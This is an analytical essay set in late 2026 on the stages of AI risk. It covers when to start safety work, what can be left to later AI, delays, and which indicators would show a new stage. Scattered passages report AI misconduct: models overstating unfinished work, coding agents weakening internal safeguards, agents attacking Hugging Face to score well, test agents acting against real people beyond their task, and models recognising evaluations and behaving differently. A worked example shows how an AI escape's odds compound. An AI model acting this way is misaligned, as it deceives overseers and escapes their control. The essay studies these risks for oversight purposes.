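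Such dates depend on fragile assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to predict when AI will outdo top experts at nearly all office work. The predicted date is June 2027 if AI gets better at judging the real value of research as fast as it gets better at judging which small experiments will work at a large scale. If it improves at judging real value only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. The difference hardly matters for a five-year project, because it is already too late to start one that would finish by either date. A two-year project that begins in December 2026 would finish eighteen months after the first date but two months before the second.

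In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks there isn't enough evidence to determine the date, and that this matters even more for everyone's combined work than for any one person's choices. One person can plan for a single date, but if everyone plans for the same one, nobody is prepared for the others.

### What people can leave to later AI

The rule for the latest useful start treats lead times as fixed, but AI may shorten them. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities for research into AI strategy, argues for this reason that many questions about later stages should be postponed ("punted"). Researchers already have more open questions than they can answer. AI will eventually make much more strategic research possible, and the people doing it will know more about the systems they face. The essay guesses that a hundredfold increase in this research is about five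 years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Researchers could then repeat a year of today's work in less than four days. Today's work is therefore worth doing mainly if it informs decisions that come before then, or if it makes AI's help arrive earlier or work better.

How far this moves a deadline depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose AI could do four of the five years of alignment research ten times faster, and the other year is spent on experiments that can't be sped up. The lead time falls to 1.4 years, and the latest useful start moves from year 1 to year 4.6. For the laws, suppose research and drafting take only half a year out of three, and votes, court cases and training officials take the rest. Doing the research and drafting ten times faster then moves the latest start by only about five months. On these numbers, people could perhaps delay alignment research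 until AI can help, but not work on the laws.

*Which questions can't we punt?* begins by assuming that a question about a later stage can wait, and then looks for a reason why it can't. Its reasons include these:

- The decision comes early. For example, people can't wait to find out which checks and balances stop working once AI does much of the work of government, because they have to repair those checks beforehand.
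- An early choice is hard to reverse or sets a lasting precedent.
- The work consists of steps that have to follow one another, so extra researchers, human or artificial, can't do them all at once.
- The work needs a coalition. Alliances and beliefs formed early may last, and many people won't be quick to take advice from AI.
- The work makes later AI more useful. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise better ones, so clearer concepts now could improve a great deal of later research.

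In earlier work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord also found that some kinds of work are most valuable early, including choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and helping the field grow, while others are most valuable late. One reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a distant danger will require.

For power concentration, the essay's approach would postpone detailed defences against coups that only much stronger AI would make possible. It would not postpone work against coups that could happen sooner, or building a coalition to oppose later ones. For misalignment, people could put off plans for arbitrarily capable superintelligence, but not research on making early systems safe enough to trust with later problems. The essay leaves open whether AI-driven biological risk will become severe early on. Even where it recommends waiting, it often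 favours a low-effort initial analysis in case waiting is a mistake.

One objection to deferral is that AI's help may come too late. In the example, alignment research could wait until year 4.6 only if AI was able to do it by then. If that ability arrives in year 5, the research finishes about five months after superhuman AI appears. *Which questions can't we punt?* acknowledges that nobody knows the order in which AI will gain abilities, and that a great deal may already have happened if strategic research comes late.

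The help may also be untrustworthy. The essay itself warns that early systems could produce large amounts of convincing "slop" for researchers to deal with, and the models of early 2026 were already presenting unfinished work as better than it was. Ronbodkin assumes that AI will improve more slowly at research that is hard to check. If that is right, alignment would be especially affected, because so much alignment work is hard to check. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project doesn't expect anyone to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help.

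There is therefore a good case for deferring work on detailed designs that depend on what future systems will be like. The case is weak for laws and coalitions. It is weakest for methods of checking safety research done by AI, because researchers need those methods before they can rely on the AI help that would justify waiting.

### Waiting for evidence before making rules

Amodei has followed a related policy of keeping rules limited until the evidence for a danger is strong. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control, but didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that laws written then would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws mainly about transparency in California, New York and Illinois, so that evidence could accumulate first.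 In January 2026, Amodei was still criticising people who had called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules, under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei accepted that stricter measures might be necessary relatively soon, but didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

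This policy has a timing problem, which Amodei partly recognises. *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses in that time. Amodei thought the country of geniuses was likely if existing trends continued for just another year or two, which means by about mid-2028. If a law takes three years, one proposed in June 2026 would come into force in mid-2029. Waiting for strong evidence is safe only if the evidence appears early enough for a law to take effect before the danger arrives.

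A legislature can reduce the problem by granting powers early and settling the details later. It could set up an inspectorate and require companies to report incidents, then let the inspectorate decide which tests a model must pass. Rules made this way are less likely to miss their target, but a broad power over AI companies would also help a president who wanted to control those companies. Amodei's proposal limits the power to block models to cases involving the four dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism.

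Amodei's position on slowing AI down has changed with the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. With the 2026 models, Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about experiments, which need suitable models, but a much weaker one about laws, coalitions and vaccine factories, which could have benefited from extra time in 2023.

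The argument that misalignment risk peaks in mildly to moderately superhuman systems supports a different division of effort. Safety work on the first human-level systems has to continue, because they are the first to pose an appreciable risk and nobody can deal with that risk later. But political work should grow at the same time, since companies and governments will need to have agreed to a high safety tax by the time the risk peaks. If the peak is in year 7 and such an agreement takes four years, negotiations have to start in year 3, before the transition has begun.

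### How much time a delay buys

Delaying the danger also gives people more time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had held back its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay; Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

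Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones the dangers themselves by much less. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on when superintelligence arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research.

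| Measure | Estimated delay | Delayed event | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks later | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
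| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

According to Gould and Bostock, the waiting periods achieve little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

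Two or three days make no difference to work with a lead time of five years. But the delay gives Anthropic the full six weeks to improve this model's security before there are new weights to steal. Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One wondered whether it would have spent those weeks refining finished models anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

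Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to leave time for an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Larsen and Dean think even their year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place. In the invented example, delaying superhuman AI by a year would move the latest start for alignment research from year 1 to year 2, which would help only if somebody started by then.

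### Protection now that adds to danger later

Measures against one risk can make the next one larger or smaller. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak places many AI policies between control and distribution. Control means restricting who can use the strongest models, publish research or release open models. Distribution means spreading access widely and making companies and governments more open about how they use AI.

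Restrictions meant to prevent misuse in one stage can make a coup more likely in the next, because they can outlast the reason for them. Suppose that in stage A, a government lets only a few trusted organisations use the best models, and that this cuts the misuse hazard from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent a year. Over four years, the chance of a misuse catastrophe falls by about 1 percentage point. But those organisations still have exclusive access when the transition starts. If that raises the power-concentration hazard in stage B from 3 to 4 per cent a year, the chance of a lasting seizure of power rises by about 1.9 points.

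The policy then causes nearly twice as many catastrophes as it prevents. Measured by permanent loss, it does about 19 times as much harm as good, because a coup in the example is ten times as severe as a misuse catastrophe. The result depends on how much exclusive access helps a coup, which nobody has measured. If the hazard rose only to about 3.5 per cent, the policy would cause about as many catastrophes as it prevented, but it would still cause more permanent loss than it prevented.

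Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Barak argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its own successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. This argument is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology, where wide access helps defenders less. It may be best to withhold dangerous biological help while sharing most other abilities, and to give courts, legislatures and outside auditors access to whatever the public can't have.

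Decisions about how widely to distribute AI can also be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A government can in principle lift a restriction, but the people with exclusive access may by then be powerful enough to stop it. Barak thinks a pause might also protect the leading AI companies from competitors, much as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons.

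Some measures help at more than one stage. Barak recommends better methods for trusting and controlling AI partly because people would need trustworthy AI to oversee governments. Stronger security for model weights keeps out thieves today and should also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company later.

### What to fix early and what to keep adjusting

Which work can wait depends on how much warning people will get. If they can expect a year's warning of a new stage, work on any protection that takes longer than a year to build has to start before the warning comes. Work on faster protections can wait for evidence that the stage is coming.

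Companies can change within weeks which requests their models refuse, how closely they monitor users and how much computing power they give to safety research. Evaluators can switch from biology to sabotage between one model and the next. A strategist should rebalance this kind of work across the risks whenever there are signs that a new stage has begun. Today's emphasis on misuse is reasonable for such work because a mistake is easy to correct.

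Governments need to start writing rules on who commands military and government AI before the need is obvious, because the rules take a long time to make and a leader who already controls the systems could block them. Governments also need to choose several independent AI suppliers before their officials depend on one. Work on DNA screening, vaccine production and alignment research whose steps must be done in order also needs to start early because it takes a long time. These commitments can include review dates so that bad rules adopted early can be changed.

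The tools for slowing AI down also have to be in place before anyone needs them. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and capabilities research, with an independent auditor checking the figures. The reports wouldn't slow AI down by themselves. But without them, a government that capped capabilities research would struggle to tell whether a company was obeying, and might have to spend the first months of an emergency setting up the audits.

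## What evidence would show that a new stage has begun

People need to notice that a new stage has begun before they can rebalance safety work for it. This may be hard because AI companies see the strongest models first and choose much of what they publish about them, and because AI may transform a software team years before it transforms an army. Governments and funders therefore need to decide in advance which signs they will act on.

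### What makes an indicator useful

An observation is evidence of a new stage if it is more likely if the stage has begun than if it hasn't. It should also come early enough to act on and be hard for the people it concerns to fake or hide.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the transition has begun. A certain sign appears 80 per cent of the time if it has begun and 20 per cent of the time if it hasn't. In 100 such situations, the transition has begun in 20, and the sign appears in 16 of those. It hasn't begun in the other 80, but the sign appears in 16 of those too. When the analyst sees the sign, the chance that the transition has begun is therefore one half:

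(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

If the analyst looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance from 50 to 80 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first, and many signs aren't. For example, when coding agents improve, every AI company's figures on agent use rise together, so a second company's figures add little evidence to the first's.

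A sign is also weaker evidence if it is easy to fake. If a company can easily produce the same figures to impress investors without any real change, the sign might appear 60 per cent of the time even when the transition hasn't begun. Seeing it would then raise the chance that the transition has begun only from 20 to 25 per cent.

A sign can also be accurate but come too late to be useful. A successful coup is strong evidence that power has become concentrated, but by then it is too late to pass laws that might have prevented it.

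### Automation of AI research

AI companies will probably automate their own research before others automate government or industry, because they have the best models and know how to use them. Their records are therefore a natural place to look for signs that the transition has begun.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that its researchers give to AI agents. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied a lot with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

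The doubling doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents completed 70 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, an increase in easy tasks from 22 to 60 per cent of the total would raise the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent with no improvement in the agents. Some of the actual increase surely comes from better models, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

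Completing tasks is also only part of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of September 2026, an earlier report in the same series, found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Even so, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

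The source of new ideas may be a better indicator than hours of work, because choosing what to try is one of the steps that keep the AI R&D multiplier low. In interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

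Measures of activity are easier to collect but harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, but that total includes any time they spend making no progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of their job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

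Anthropic instead measures the share of its research that AI leads, meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The measure relies partly on ratings by Claude itself.

### How much faster progress has become

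If AI speeds up AI research, models should improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether they do. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and looked at internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high as in that period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and found that AI could not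 yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

These numbers give a rough AI R&D multiplier. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. But the multiplier counts only progress in algorithms, and part of the earlier progress came from greater computing power. If computing power contributed half of the earlier progress and still contributes at the same rate, progress in algorithms has tripled and the multiplier is about 2.1. If the overall pace had tripled, this second calculation would give about 2.8. All three estimates are below 3, the lowest multiplier for which Greenblatt estimated the risk from misalignment.

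Readers cannot properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. The best evidence about the start of the transition is therefore partly secret, and the reason for keeping it secret will get stronger as the evidence gets more alarming.

### Paid work outside AI companies

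The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures AI progress in ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

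A score like this measures capability level, whereas the transition stage depends on whether clients actually replace people. Some invented prices show how the two are connected. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $50 and checking it costs $200. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer only if the agent fails, spends on average:

- $1,225 if the agent succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time,
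- $1,040 if it succeeds 21 per cent of the time,
- $837 if it succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time.

At these prices, trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Replacement might therefore barely begin as scores rise from 2.5 to 21 per cent, then spread quickly over the next few percentage points.

For the same reason, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that agents became 16 times as capable. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. Benchmarks can often show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. METR is having trouble with its own tests too, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

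What clients buy would be a better indicator of the transition. Freelance platforms could publish how many projects go to people, at what price, and how much of each project people still do. Payroll and tax records cover far more of the economy, but they come out later and don't show whether a job disappeared because of AI or a recession.

### Signs that power is concentrating

None of these figures show who controls AI. Three measures would give more direct evidence about power concentration.

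One piece of evidence is the time gap between internal and released models. It should be measured from the day a company starts using a model internally to the day outsiders can use an equally good one from any developer. The gap matters because exclusive access is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes, and it matters more as progress speeds up.

Companies could report the date of first internal use to a regulator without revealing how a model works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, offers some precedent because it also covers unreleased models. But the gap between internal use and public release is weak evidence by itself, because a company may widen it for a good reason. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause gives Anthropic more exclusive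 access to its models whether or not anyone there wants power.

A regulator would therefore also need to know who may use the strongest systems during the gap. It could count the people who can use them without monitoring, and the independent organisations that have access, such as outside auditors, courts and a legislature. It would be a bad sign if both numbers fell, because unmonitored use would then be limited to a smaller group, with fewer outsiders able to see what that group did.

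OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows why both counts are necessary. On 7 August, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities, the company moved all work with it into more secure research environments. This was sensible protection against theft and against the model itself, but somebody who wanted to restrict a model to a few loyal colleagues could take the same step. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know whether the records of how people use the model are seen by anyone the head of the company can't dismiss.

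The third measure is how far AI has replaced staff in government and the armed forces, especially people whose refusal could stop an illegal order. Suppose an order needs 40 people to carry it out, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 per cent. If AI reduces the 40 people to four, the chance falls to 19 per cent.

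A count of the people who can check a government's leaders should cover those who decide whether to arrest, prosecute, dismiss, censor or use force. Total staff numbers would be a poor substitute, because an agency could automate thousands of payroll jobs without weakening any check on its leaders, or remove an important check by replacing a dozen lawyers. The count should also exclude people who only appear to decide. An official who approves a thousand AI recommendations a day isn't much of a check, and a government could keep such officials to inflate the count. Inspectors could test for this by submitting some orders that a careful official ought to reject and recording how many the officials approve.

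Contracts give earlier warning than staff numbers, because a ministry has to buy a system before it can replace staff with it. A contract can also state whose instructions the system follows when two authorities disagree. Several large contracts that put one leader's orders first would be stronger evidence of danger than heavy job losses.

### Superhuman ability in one field

AI has already surpassed people at some of the hardest work in mathematics. In November 2026, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) explains that this means multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25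 steps, and no method can do much better. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37.

Superintelligence, however, requires such ability in nearly every field, and mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, and the work doesn't require a laboratory or waiting for customers or voters to react. Mistakes can also be found quickly, whereas a mistake in a plan for reforming an army might take years to discover. The day after OpenAI released a set of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

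In the month of the Riemann proof, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fell short of a human professional on almost six projects in ten. OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models, even though code, like a proof, is fairly easy to check.

The results in mathematics are therefore modest evidence that the superhuman stage has begun. Suppose such results are 95 per cent likely if the stage has begun, and 60 per cent likely if AI is superhuman only in fields with quick, reliable checking. The results would then raise the probability that the stage has begun from, say, 20 per cent to 28 per cent.

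The best evidence would be AI outperforming leading experts in several fields where results are slow to check, such as experimental biology, military strategy, running a large organisation and choosing research directions. Some of these abilities also bear more directly on the danger, because a misaligned system trying to take control would need to plan, deceive and organise much more than it would need to prove theorems.

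The superhuman stage can begin before any system is superhuman at everything. A system with extraordinary skill at cyberattacks and average skill at most other things could do great damage. One with extraordinary skill at AI research could soon produce a successor without its weaknesses. AI research is therefore the field to watch most closely, because superhuman ability there could lead to superhuman ability in other fields with little further warning.

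### What companies' thresholds measure

AI companies have their own lists of signs, called capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. The three best-known frameworks measure different things:

| Company | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Speed of research |
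| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in areas such as biology, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | What a model can do in each area |
| Google DeepMind | Abilities that could help AI to "undermine human control" | What a model could do against the people overseeing it |

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while Critical means that it could open new ones. A model can be at different levels in different areas. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex, an older coding model, as High in biology but not in AI self-improvement. One test for Critical self-improvement in that version of the framework was that AI had cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 figure. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is much lower, so the two companies could report very different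 results about equally capable systems.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had seen in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. An announcement made before a model meets the threshold is more useful to other people than one made afterwards, provided that it leads to action.

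The months before this announcement showed how much measurements of AI's effect on research depend on who makes them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and imprecise to provide much evidence about the risk. In August, Anthropic changed the threshold and told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

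The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but under a single cut-off it can determine whether a company has to act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A company would gain less from rounding in its own favour if there were several smaller thresholds, each with its own modest requirement, or if an outside evaluator decided close cases.

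A threshold for one model can also miss a danger that comes from a whole research programme. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research separately from safeguards for particular models.

There is even less agreement about loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found no consensus on what the term means or how capable an AI would have to be to cause it. Some of the definitions they reviewed require AI more intelligent than people, some require superintelligence, and one requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether people could regain control afterwards. Stix and colleagues proposed no thresholds and left open how several capabilities might combine.

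Improvements in several skills could together raise a risk far more than an improvement in any one of them. Suppose that to escape, an AI must break into a computer, hide its activity and persuade somebody to help, with a 30 per cent chance of success at each step. If the steps are independent, its chance of escaping is 2.7 per cent. If the chance of success at each step rises to 60 per cent, its chance of escaping rises to 21.6 per cent, eight times as high. A company that had set its alarm at 70 per cent for each skill would miss this increase.

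Because the necessary capabilities are so uncertain, Stix and colleagues recommend watching what people let AI do: where they use it, what tools and resources it has, and what it may do without asking. This information is easier to get than a forecast of abilities. A company knows which passwords its agents hold, even if it doesn't know what they could do with them. These facts also show how much authority people have handed to AI, which helps to track the transition.

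### Tests that models recognise

Many of these thresholds rely on behavioural tests, which are losing some of their value because of evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) explains that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. Small inconsistencies in a simulated office, such as files with implausible data, can reveal that it isn't real.

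Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence of safety when a misaligned model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is seriously misaligned. A well-aligned model always passes the test, while a misaligned one passes 30 per cent of the time if it believes the situation is real. A pass then lowers the chance of serious misalignment from 20 to 7 per cent. Now suppose a misaligned model suspects a test in 96 per cent of cases, and always behaves well when it does. It passes about 97 per cent of the time, so the test results look better, but a pass lowers the chance of serious misalignment only from 20 to 19.5 per cent.

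That is the worst case. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. Models that are aware of a test don't always behave well either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so to score well on a test. A failed test is therefore still informative, and it may be especially worrying if the model suspected it was being watched.

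Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or rely more on what models do in real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. This monitoring has already revealed problems that a standard test might have missed. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

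But monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that allow people to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned about the problem in May. This weakening is a useful indicator of rising misalignment risk because it can appear before a model does anything terrible. If people can see less of what AI does each year, a fall in recorded incidents also becomes less reassuring.

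### The position in December 2026

By these indicators, the transition has begun inside AI companies. Several measures with different weaknesses support this conclusion, and it would be surprising if they all did so while AI was still only a convenience for researchers. The transition is at an early stage, because people still choose most of the ideas and AI has probably only about doubled the speed of algorithmic progress.

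The evidence about the rest of the economy is weaker. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI can do a large minority of some freelance work, but it doesn't measure how many clients have stopped hiring people. Governments and armed forces have no comparable figures on how many decisions people can still refuse to carry out. These figures are the most important missing measurement for the claim about power concentration, and a legislature could require ministries to start collecting them within months.

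Measures against misuse are probably widening the gap between internal and public models, at least at Anthropic. Access to the strongest systems has narrowed for similar reasons. Both changes create an opportunity to seize power that did not exist when companies released their best models as soon as they could, though neither is strong evidence that anyone is preparing to do so.

The superhuman stage has not begun in general. AI is superhuman in parts of mathematics but well below good professionals at much ordinary work. This could change within months if AI started to make the most important contributions to training AI without human help. METR's interviewees at Anthropic already described "signs of life" of such contributions.

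Behaviour that the staged view associates mainly with later systems has already appeared. In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute suspended its highest-risk tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Such misconduct doesn't show that superhuman AI has arrived. The first serious incidents of misalignment happened during the first or second stage, so they can't mark the start of the third.

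### What would count against each claim

Years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence. Suppose one theory implies a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another implies 0.5 per cent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 86 per cent under the first theory and 98 per cent under the second. Someone who initially thought both theories equally likely would still give the first a 47 per cent chance of being right. Near misses, attempts and measurements of ability are more frequent than catastrophes, so they can settle disagreements sooner.

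The misuse claim would be weaker if novices with models from late 2026 did no better in a real laboratory than novices with only the internet. It would also be weaker if open-weight models with dangerous skills circulated for two years with no increase in serious attempts at misuse or in the damage they did. The most direct evidence against it would be that current systems had come close to causing catastrophes more often by acting unprompted than through attacks by people.

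The claim about power concentration has two parts that could fail separately. The first would fail if superhuman AI arrived while people still carried out most government decisions, because there would have been no separate stage in which power concentration could be the main danger. It would be evidence against the second if many states automated their ministries and armies and their leaders still lost elections, obeyed courts and left office. That evidence would be stronger if some leaders had tried to misuse those systems and failed, because it would show that the new checks worked under pressure. The claim would also be weaker if investigators found more cases of military AI disobeying lawful commanders than of commanders giving it unlawful orders.

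The misalignment claim is the hardest to test before it is too late, but some evidence could come early. The expected steep rise in risk would look less likely if cheating on tasks at the limit of models' ability became both rarer and less serious over several generations of models. This would have to happen in real work that showed no signs of being a test.

Audits could provide more evidence. Researchers can plant hidden goals in copies of a model and ask a separate team to find them. Suppose the auditors find nine out of ten planted goals, then find no hidden goal in the model the company intends to use. If the chance that this model had one was 20 per cent before the audit, it falls to about 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that goals which arise during training are as easy to find as planted ones, and that auditors can still understand a system more capable than they are. Misalignment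 would no longer be the most likely of the three dangers if a series of superhuman models passed audits for which both assumptions held, while people kept trying to use those models to seize power.
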